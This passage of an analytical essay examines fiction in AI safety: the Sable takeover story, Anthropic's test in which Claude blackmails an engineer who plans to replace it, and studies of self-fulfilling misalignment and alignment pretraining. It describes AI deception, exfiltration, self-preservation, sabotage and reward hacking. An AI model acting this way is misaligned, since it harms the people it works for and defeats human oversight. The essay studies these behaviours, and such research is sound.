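People can usually remember how they found a website, so a self-report like this is decent evidence of the route they took. It can't show that they would have stayed away without the novel. Suppose that 400 people name HPMOR, and that 240 of them had friends or favourite blogs that would have led them to LessWrong within a year or two. The novel then added the other 160. But it may also have brought in some of the friends whom other respondents named, and those respondents would be counted under friends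 instead of HPMOR. The number of people the novel added could therefore be higher or lower than the number who named it.

The survey also reached only people who were still visiting the site, so it would have missed anyone who disliked Harry, gave up after a few chapters and avoided the author's other work. Joining a forum is very different from working on AI safety, so the figure of a quarter of LessWrong's users can't be assumed to hold for the field.

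Some funders thought the evidence good enough to act on. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund for work on the distant future, granted $28,000 to give printed copies of HPMOR to winners of mathematics olympiads. The plan made sense because mathematically gifted teenagers are the people most likely to enjoy the book and to be useful in AI research, but some members of the EA Forum thought it a strange use of charitable money. If the funders had chosen which winners got the book by lottery, they could have compared those who received it with those who didn't to see whether it had any effect.

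### Stories to order

In a 2023 call for AI fables, Bard gave two reasons for using fiction. The first was that conveying an intuition differs from conveying an idea. People spend their lives modelling other people, so they tend to imagine an AI as a person, even after being told that its psychology may be alien. A story can show characters dealing with a mind unlike their own. Second, Bard thought that the people building AI, as well as the general public, would benefit from an intuitive grasp of why others were worried.

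Damon Sasi, a writer who had helped Bard develop the idea, also hoped for stories about characters who live like people who work on AI risk. Characters who face the end of the world in fiction usually fight it all day, but people who work on AI risk spend most of the day among others who aren't concerned about it and may find them odd. Sasi thought readers who find the subject frightening or depressing could learn how to bear it from characters in that position.

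A contest followed and drew between 33 and 40 submissions in about two months, depending on how one counts. Some entrants had never written fiction before. A writing retreat that September produced about 21 more stories and scripts.

Richard Ngo won the first prize of $1,500 with "The King and the Golem", about how hard it is to find good grounds for trusting a person or a tool, and what people lose by trusting nothing. Alexander Wales won second prize with "The Oracle and the Agent", in which people defer to a machine that makes better decisions than they do. Each decision is reasonable, but small inconsistencies add up to a calamity. This danger is hard to show in a killer-robot film because there is no moment when someone obviously should have shut the machine down.

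The contest got people to write, but its effect on readers is unknown. Most of the stories appeared where people already think about AI risk, so they had little chance of attracting a large and varied audience, the one advantage that Rahmani and colleagues think stories may have. One entrant did approach Rational Animations, a YouTube channel, about filming short comic scripts in which useful tools accidentally end the world.

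### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reached a much larger audience with their bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that any company that builds a superhuman AI with present methods will cause human extinction, and that governments should stop all companies from doing so. A good deal of the book is fiction.

Many chapters open with a parable. In one, bird-like aliens feel that a nest ought to hold a prime number of stones, and find it hard to believe that an intelligent creature could disagree. Like the Babyeaters, they show how arbitrary a deeply felt value can look from outside. In another, a king offers a fortune to anyone who can turn lead into gold, but will execute the whole village of anyone who tries and fails. An alchemist is confident enough to try. The parable compares AI developers to alchemists who have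 recipes but don't understand chemistry, and who gamble with their neighbours' lives as well as their own.

The middle of the book is a longer story about an AI named Sable. A company called Galvanic runs it overnight on 200,000 chips to work on famous mathematical problems. Sable realizes that its makers will change it if they learn what it wants, so it hides its plans. It gets copies of itself out of the company, acquires money and finds people to work for it. It later releases an engineered virus that gives its victims cancer. The survivors depend on AI for treatments and hand over more and more computing power, until Sable no longer needs them.

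Yudkowsky and Soares present the story of Sable as one possible path, not a forecast. They compare the future to an ice cube in hot water, which will predictably melt even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go. The story is for readers who accept that a machine might want to be rid of them but can't imagine how it would manage it. That is a legitimate use of a story, but support for the book's main claim, that every path ends the same way, has to come from the chapters of argument.

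Reviewers disagreed about how well the fiction works. David Shariatmadari in the *Guardian* praised the book's clarity but found its conclusions hard to accept. Scott Alexander, who shares many of the authors' fears, was unhappy with the Sable story because it relies on a new technique that suddenly makes the AI far more capable. He had helped write "AI 2027", where the same danger builds up over several years. Clara Collier, in *Asterisk* magazine, thought the authors' case depended on such a leap and that they hadn't argued for it properly.

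Alexander and Collier have a point, because a reader who doubts that AI will improve in one great leap can finish the book thinking that the danger depends on that leap. A story with slower progress would have answered more readers' doubts, though more characters would have had to miss more warnings.

Some readers of Alexander's review also questioned whether many copies of an AI would work together as Sable's do. One pointed out that two copies of the chess program Stockfish play to beat each other. But each copy is built to win for its own side. Copies that were all built to bring about the same state of the world would have more reason to cooperate, although they would still have to work out what the others were doing.

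### Something to describe to policymakers

AI companies use invented situations too. In 2025 Anthropic reported an exercise in which its model Claude, working for a made-up company, read emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. In many runs, Claude threatened to expose him. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the purpose of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results visceral enough to make the risk real to people who had never considered it (quoted in Willison 2026).

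The researcher's reasoning is close to Bard's, but Anthropic's staff invented only the company and the affair, and left the model to decide what to do. Its threat is therefore evidence about that model in a way that Sable's virus, which was written into the plot, can't be. But the staff chose a situation in which blackmail was an obvious move, and a situation chosen because it will alarm people is a poor guide to how often a model would behave like this in an ordinary office.

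The remark is one employee's account, and others at Anthropic may have had different reasons for running the exercise. In it, the employee also doesn't say whether the policymakers were moved. If Green and Brock's students are any guide, some people who heard about the blackmail will remember the engineer but forget that he was fictional.

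## Fiction as training data for AI systems

Claude, the model that threatened the fictional engineer, learned from text that included many stories about machines turning on their makers. Self-fulfilling misalignment is the hypothesis that AI systems behave badly partly because their training text describes AI systems behaving badly.

### From a story to a model's behaviour

The hypothesis has four steps.

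1. In pretraining, a model learns to predict how a text continues. It will predict a story about a spaceship's computer better if it has picked up what such computers usually do in stories.
2. The model ends up with an expectation of how "an AI" acts, much as it has an expectation of how a butler talks.
3. In post-training, developers train the model to answer as one particular character, a helpful assistant, and they usually tell it that this assistant is an AI. Their examples show what the assistant should do in the situations they thought of.
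4. In a situation unlike any of those examples, the model falls back on what it expects of AIs in general.

A company might connect a model to its office email after post-training it entirely on polite conversations. The model then finds a message saying that a newer model will replace it on Friday. None of those conversations covered a situation like this, but a great many stories do, and in most of them the machine resists.

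Two of the steps are open to doubt. The training text also contains friendly robots, software manuals and dull news reports about chatbots, so what the model learns about AI may not be especially sinister. And the model may generalise good behaviour from the developers' examples to new situations, in which case the stories won't matter much.

The idea that a language model plays characters is a few years older than the hypothesis. The pseudonymous writer janus described language models as simulators in a 2022 essay. A 2023 LessWrong post proposed the "Waluigi effect", named after a villain in Nintendo's games. The post suggested that training a model to play a well-behaved character makes the opposite character easier to bring out, partly because so many fictional characters turn out to be villains in disguise.

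Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout, named the hypothesis in March 2025 in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models*. His main example was nonfiction, a blog post arguing that powerful models will probably have bad goals. If developers train a powerful model to predict that post, he wrote, the model becomes more likely to adopt bad goals. On this view, the AI safety community's warnings could help cause the behavior they describe. Turner wanted researchers to measure the effect in existing models, compare remedies on a small scale, and then have an AI company try the best ones on a large scale. He told Transformer, for its article *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, that the hypothesis was still "pretty hypothetical".

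Under Turner's post, a commenter proposed training a small, cheerful model on gloomy essays and short stories about misaligned AI, to see whether it got worse. The reply was that similar evidence already existed, and that it would be more useful to scatter such text through a model's pretraining. A forum list of *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment* includes one experiment of the kind the reply may have meant, called "Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking". (Reward hacking is getting a high score without doing the intended task, as the boat in *CoastRunners* did.)

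### Four models with different reading

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment requested in the reply. They trained language models that differed mainly in what their pretraining text contained about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than the leading commercial models, and learned from about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

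The researchers trained the first model on ordinary web text and the second on the same text with nearly everything about AI removed. They trained the third and fourth on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, written by other language models, that made up about 1% of the total. The third model's documents showed AIs behaving badly, and the fourth's showed them behaving well. The documents were written as research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film plot summaries.

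The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions. Each describes a situation and offers two actions, one of them misaligned. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 from essays, blog posts and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 from a textbook. The sources included "AI 2027", and one question puts the model in Agent-4's position and asks how it would design its successor.

All the synthetic documents dealt with situations like those in the article-based questions, with about 2,800 documents per question for each kind of behaviour. The researchers wrote no documents for the textbook questions, so those questions are a fairer test of whether what a model learned carries over to other situations. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before and after post-training. The figures for after post-training come from tests with the instruction "You are an AI assistant."

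| Pretraining text | Articles, before | Textbook, before | Articles, after | Textbook, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

Adding documents about well-behaved AIs (the bottom row) helped far more than removing text about AI, and it helped almost as much on questions with no matching documents. All four models then had the same post-training, and most of the benefit remained. When the instruction also called the model helpful, honest and harmless, the rates on the article questions fell to 34%, 28%, 21% and 9%.

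The evidence that bad examples do harm is less consistent. The rate of misaligned choices rose from 45% to 51%, but random guessing would produce 50%, so the model may only have become worse at telling the answers apart. The rate did not rise on the textbook questions. After post-training, the model trained on examples of misaligned AIs did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to find and suppress in post-training, as other researchers have reported for toxic text.

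That surprising result depended on when the documents appeared in training. The researchers also trained versions with synthetic text about misaligned AIs only in the last 9% or the last 1% of training. On the article questions, these versions chose the misaligned action 67% and about 74% of the time, respectively, well above chance. After post-training they still did so about 47% of the time, compared with 41% for the model trained on ordinary text. These versions are the study's best evidence that text about misbehaving AIs can make a model more misaligned.

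Training on good examples late also reduced the number needed. Adding half a billion tokens about aligned AIs at the very end reduced misaligned choices on the article questions to about 1% before post-training and 14% after it. The post-trained models that had learned from text about aligned AIs showed a small loss of ability, scoring 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven standard tests.

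Other researchers had found that training a model on a narrow kind of bad advice, such as harmful medical tips, can make it behave badly in general. Tice and colleagues trained their four models on such advice, and all four began to behave badly. The one that had already learned from examples of aligned AIs did no better than the rest.

Choosing between two written answers is also much easier than behaving well over a long task. When Tice and colleagues gave the questions to GPT-5.2, a commercial model, it chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time. When told to answer as a misaligned AI would, it chose that action 99% of the time. Capable models can therefore identify the answer the questioner wants, so a good score from one would mean very little. The small models are more informative because their answers mostly reflect how they predict an AI would act, but they can't use tools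 or carry out plans. The researchers could afford only one full training run for each mixture, at about $35,000 a run, so they don't know how much the results would vary by chance between runs.

### The blackmail test

In a test by Anthropic, Claude discovers that a man named Kyle Johnson is having an affair. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in 80%, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Anthropic says it hasn't seen the models do this in real use.

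In May 2026 Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, reported what Anthropic had learned about the causes. They had started with three hypotheses:

1. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless had rewarded this kind of behaviour by accident.
2. Training for other purposes, such as making Claude more capable, had spread into bad behaviour.
3. The safety training had a gap, and in that gap Claude fell back on expectations from pretraining.

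They now think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, and almost none of it involved using tools such as email. In their account, the model treats the test as the opening of a dramatic story and continues it the way such stories usually go.

In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 had a chance to sabotage cancer research. It did so much more often when the scenario gave the AI a different, randomly chosen name than when the AI was called Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had tied good behaviour to the Claude character without changing the model's general picture of AIs. But Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved fairly often under its own name, so the name can't be the whole explanation.

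The researchers also tried to change the general picture directly. They had a model write stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. They then trained a model on 14 million tokens of these stories before its training in conversation. It misbehaved significantly less in their tests, although none of the stories had been written to resemble them.

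A second set of about 12,000 stories showed characters with what the researchers call good "mental health". The characters set boundaries, cope with self-criticism and stay calm in difficult conversations, and the narrator explains what they are thinking. Many of the plots are just awkward conversations with users. Adding these stories to other training documents reduced blackmail and similar behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

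The largest reported drop in blackmail, from 65% to 19%, came from combining many documents about the constitution with stories, so it doesn't show how much the stories contributed. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which kinds of stories are needed. They believe the stories' attention to mental health matters, but allow that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

Other kinds of training data also worked, and fiction was not clearly the best. In another experiment, the researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples in which an assistant passes up a chance to misbehave. Its average rate of misbehaviour over three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more examples to about 1%. Training on conversations in which Claude advises a person facing an ethical dilemma did as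 well, with just 3 million tokens. The stories may therefore have worked because of the explanations in them, which don't require a plot.

The researchers argue against the first two hypotheses on the grounds that blackmail should have increased during later training if that training was causing it, but instead it kept falling. However, the experiment used a selection of training aimed at harmlessness, which they themselves thought most likely to reduce bad behaviour. The result is therefore weak evidence against the second hypothesis, that training for other purposes caused the blackmail.

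Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't replace good training later on, and wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. They tested mainly Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and other companies might get different results. Claude Opus 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in these tests, but the researchers can't rule out that it would act harmfully in situations the tests don't cover.

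Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations much like those in the blackmail tests, and the model's blackmail rate dropped almost to zero. But it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

### Whether science fiction caused the blackmail

The Next Web ran a headline saying that Claude had learned to blackmail from stories about evil AI, and Ars Technica ran a similar one, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). Anthropic had given some reason for these headlines by publicly blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." But internet text includes essays, news reports and LessWrong posts as well as fiction.

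In their technical account, Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely learned these expectations for AIs through science fiction stories". They didn't test this guess, but they did test, at least in part, their claim that safety training had left a gap.

Their experiments with stories don't establish the guess about where the blackmail came from either. Stories about good AIs could reduce blackmail even if the model had learned it from thrillers about human beings, or had reasoned that a threat would serve the goal it had been given.

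Tice and colleagues removed text instead of adding it, which comes closer to testing the headline's claim, but they removed far more than fiction. Their filter discarded any document that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet, the murderous computers of *2001* and *The Terminator*. It also discarded documents that mentioned OpenAI, large language models or the safety organisation MIRI, and those that contained both a word like "robot" and a word like "dangerous". It removed about 9% of the pretraining text, and the most common triggers included "machine learning" and "neural networks". One discarded document was a news report about military ethics, and another was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a course on networking. The improvement from 45% to 31% could have come from removing the fiction, the nonfiction or both.

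That study's most direct evidence about fiction concerns good AIs. The researchers tried two collections of stories, one of classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI, and found that both worked much worse than the synthetic documents. They suggest that a novel conveys little about AI per page because most of its words go to scenery, plot and other characters. They add that their models may have been too small to apply lessons from everyday fiction to high-stakes decisions. If the first explanation is right, novels about evil AIs should also have little effect, and a blunt essay predicting that AIs will resist shutdown might do more harm than a film script. But the synthetic documents were also much closer to the test questions than the stories were, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fiction.

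A better experiment would train several copies of a model from the beginning and give them all the same post-training. Before pretraining, the researchers would remove a different kind of text for each copy:

- nothing;
- fiction about misbehaving AIs;
- nonfiction about misbehaving AIs;
- stories in which human beings blackmail or betray someone;
- an equal amount of fiction about other things.

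Each copy would then take the blackmail test. If the blackmail rate fell sharply for the second copy and hardly at all for the others, the headline would be right. If the rate fell most for the third, researchers' own warnings would be the more likely cause. If it fell for the fourth, the model had probably learned to blackmail from stories about people. The last copy would show whether removing any large body of fiction has the same effect.

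Each copy would need several training runs to rule out luck, and the model would have to be capable enough to handle email, so probably only a large company could afford it. A cheaper version would use the finding that text seen late in training has the strongest effect. Researchers could briefly train copies of one finished small model on equal amounts of evil-AI stories, evil-AI essays or human thrillers. That would show which kind of text can make a model worse, but not which kind had made Claude worse.

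Even clear evidence that fiction contributes to blackmail might not make fiction the only cause. If the model blackmails only when it has learned from such stories and its safety training also has a gap, fixing either problem would stop the blackmail. Developers can close a gap in their own training much more easily than they can change seventy years of science fiction.

### Stories as a source of norms

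Researchers were using stories to teach machines good behaviour before most people had heard of language models. *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) used *Goofus & Gallant*, a comic strip that an American children's magazine has published since 1940. In each strip Gallant behaves properly and Goofus improperly, so the examples are already labelled as good or bad behaviour. Most stories leave their morals unstated, which makes them harder for a machine to use.

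The researchers took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017 and replaced the boys' names with pronouns. They trained several programs on half of the sentences and tested how well they sorted the other half into proper and improper behaviour. The best, an early language model called BERT, got 90.8% right, compared with 61.4% before this training. Twenty people who did the same task agreed with the comic 81.8% of the time. BERT probably scored higher because it had been trained on the comic's particular idea of manners, not because it had a better grasp of manners in general.

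Frazier and colleagues hoped this knowledge of good and bad behaviour could give a machine a starting point, or statistical prior, before it began to learn from what people do. They report that their programs did adequately on plot events from a 1928 book of stock plots and from summaries of science-fiction shows, without training on either. They also note that the comic strip used for training teaches American values. A program that can recognise bad behaviour may still not avoid it, and these programs took no actions of their own.

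Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) drew the moral problems in *SciFi-Benchmark* from 824 works, including films, television, novels and nonfiction books about AI. They asked a language model to recall the moments in these works when an AI or robot made an important decision. For each moment, the model described the situation and suggested other things the machine could have done, which produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers. The model worked from memory and made mistakes. For example, it gave Skynet the motive of saving the planet, but in *The Terminator* Skynet attacks because it sees people as a threat to itself.

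Three people judged answers to 51 of the questions, which came from six works, including "Runaround", *R.U.R.* and *The Terminator*. The main results use only the 189 answers on which all three agreed. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then judged the same answers, with or without a set of rules to apply.

| Source of the decision | Agreement with the human judges |
|---|---|
| The machines in the stories | 21.2% |
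| Random choice | 52.4% |
| Gemini without rules | 79.4% |
| Gemini with Asimov's Three Laws | 91.0% |
| Gemini with a revised version of the Three Laws | 95.8% |

Rules drawn from science fiction helped, as the researchers had expected, but a light revision of Asimov's 1942 laws did as well as any other set. Longer sets were more useful when the researchers told Gemini to swap its ideas of good and bad. Agreement then fell to 23.3% without rules but stayed at 92.3% with a 128-rule set about as long as a short novel.

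The jump from 79.4% to 95.8% overstates what the rules achieved, because Gemini's task was also easier with them. It only had to check whether an answer broke a rule, instead of judging whether the answer was desirable. Using only unanimous answers also favoured the clearest cases, such as whether to start a nuclear war.

Sermanet and colleagues conclude more broadly that a machine with broad intelligence will naturally have common sense and is therefore unlikely to turn the world into paperclips. This assumes that a machine that knows what people approve of will also care about it, an inference Yudkowsky objected to in his argument with Barnett. Anthropic's test gives a concrete reason to doubt that inference. The model would probably have passed a multiple-choice test on blackmail, but in one transcript it writes that using the affair "could be considered blackmail", calls the matter a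 grey area, and decides to do it anyway.

The benchmark also includes a rough count of the reasons fictional machines go wrong. A language model sorted about 13,000 moments by cause. The most common was misinterpreting instructions, at 14.8%, while self-preservation accounted for 5.1%. The labels are only as reliable as the model's memory, but they suggest that self-preservation drives fictional machines less often than Anthropic's statement implies. A model might still learn that machines behave badly when someone is about to switch them off, because stories that raise the possibility of a shutdown usually make it important to the plot.

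### Whether authors should write kinder machines

Ed Finn, who directs a centre for science and the imagination at Arizona State University, thinks people have given AI the wrong stories to learn from. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) compares them to parents who tell a toddler about every bad decision in human history and only occasionally about something that went well. He thinks removing bad examples from a model's "imagination diet", his term for what a mind takes in, isn't enough, because the model also needs stories about robots behaving well. The results of Tice and colleagues support this view for documents, though not yet for stories.

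One project had already begun to produce such stories. Scott Alexander and his colleagues on "AI 2027" had written a sceptical post about self-fulfilling misalignment. They ended it by asking whether, if the hypothesis were true, someone could solve alignment by writing a few thousand books about well-behaved AI. "At the time, I thought I was joking," Alexander wrote in a grant announcement quoted in *Here's an Idea for You* (2025). The grant gave Aaron Silverbook $5,000 for about five thousand such novels.

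Silverbook's company is called Hyperstition, a word for a fiction that makes itself come true. He used AI to write the novels, and in *Silicon Morality Plays* he explains that they retell well-known plots that are out of copyright. For example, Huckleberry Finn has a helpful AI companion who never turns evil. On the funding page, *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, he puts the output at roughly a billion tokens.

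Novels of this kind made up one of the story collections that disappointed Tice and colleagues. The other followed a plan that Silverbook describes in *Special Persona Training*. He invented a race of perfectly benevolent, angelic beings, with a symbol for a name, rather than trying to outweigh all the stories about bad AIs. Developers can train a model on stories about these beings and then tell it that it is one of them. Silverbook reports that this works, and Tice and colleagues found some improvement too. But Silverbook also found, tentatively, that stories helped less than text that simply repeats that the beings are always kind.

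A critic guesses in *Machining Friction* that the five thousand novels are "mind-numbingly dull", and asks whether people want fiction that is interesting or fiction that is healthy. Silverbook may share some of this concern, since Gwern's *‘fiction by AI’ tag* lists a 2026 "Unslop Contest" under both Gwern's and Silverbook's names, and "slop" is slang for careless AI writing. But nobody has to read the novels for pleasure. The critic's worry would be more serious if human authors felt obliged to write the same way.

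Novelists have little reason to change their work for the sake of AI training. A novel of 100,000 words is about 130,000 tokens, or one four-millionth of the text that Tice and colleagues first trained their small models on, and commercial models learn from many times more. A commenter under Turner's post made the same point about essays, doubting that writers who censored themselves would make any difference among trillions of tokens. Developers, by contrast, can produce as many stories as they like and add them to the training data when they will have the most effect, as Kutasov and colleagues did.

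Developers can also leave text out of the training data. Another commenter thought sites where people discuss misaligned AI have a duty to block the programs that collect training text. Blocking them would not affect readers, but the evidence for doing so is mixed, since the models that did best had learned from plenty of text about dangerous AI. Tice and colleagues see a stronger case for removing certain technical material, such as detailed descriptions of how people monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching.

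If authors stopped writing about dangerous machines, people would lose something as well. *WarGames* led President Reagan to ask a question his generals needed to answer, and a film about a well-behaved military computer would not have. One frightening story probably has a tiny effect on a future model, but at least sometimes has a large effect on a human reader.

Authors who want to help have better options than writing cheerful stories. Tice and colleagues note that their documents about aligned AIs often show an AI considering the wrong action and rejecting it. Kutasov and colleagues got their best results from text that explained the reasons for a choice. A story in which a machine finds the emails about Kyle, sees what it could do with them and decides against it also has a conflict, which writers of good futures usually struggle to find.

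Anyone writing or selecting such stories would also need to be careful about what counts as kindness. The humanoids in "With Folded Hands" are gentle, patient and devoted to human happiness, and a careless editor could easily mistake them for good examples.
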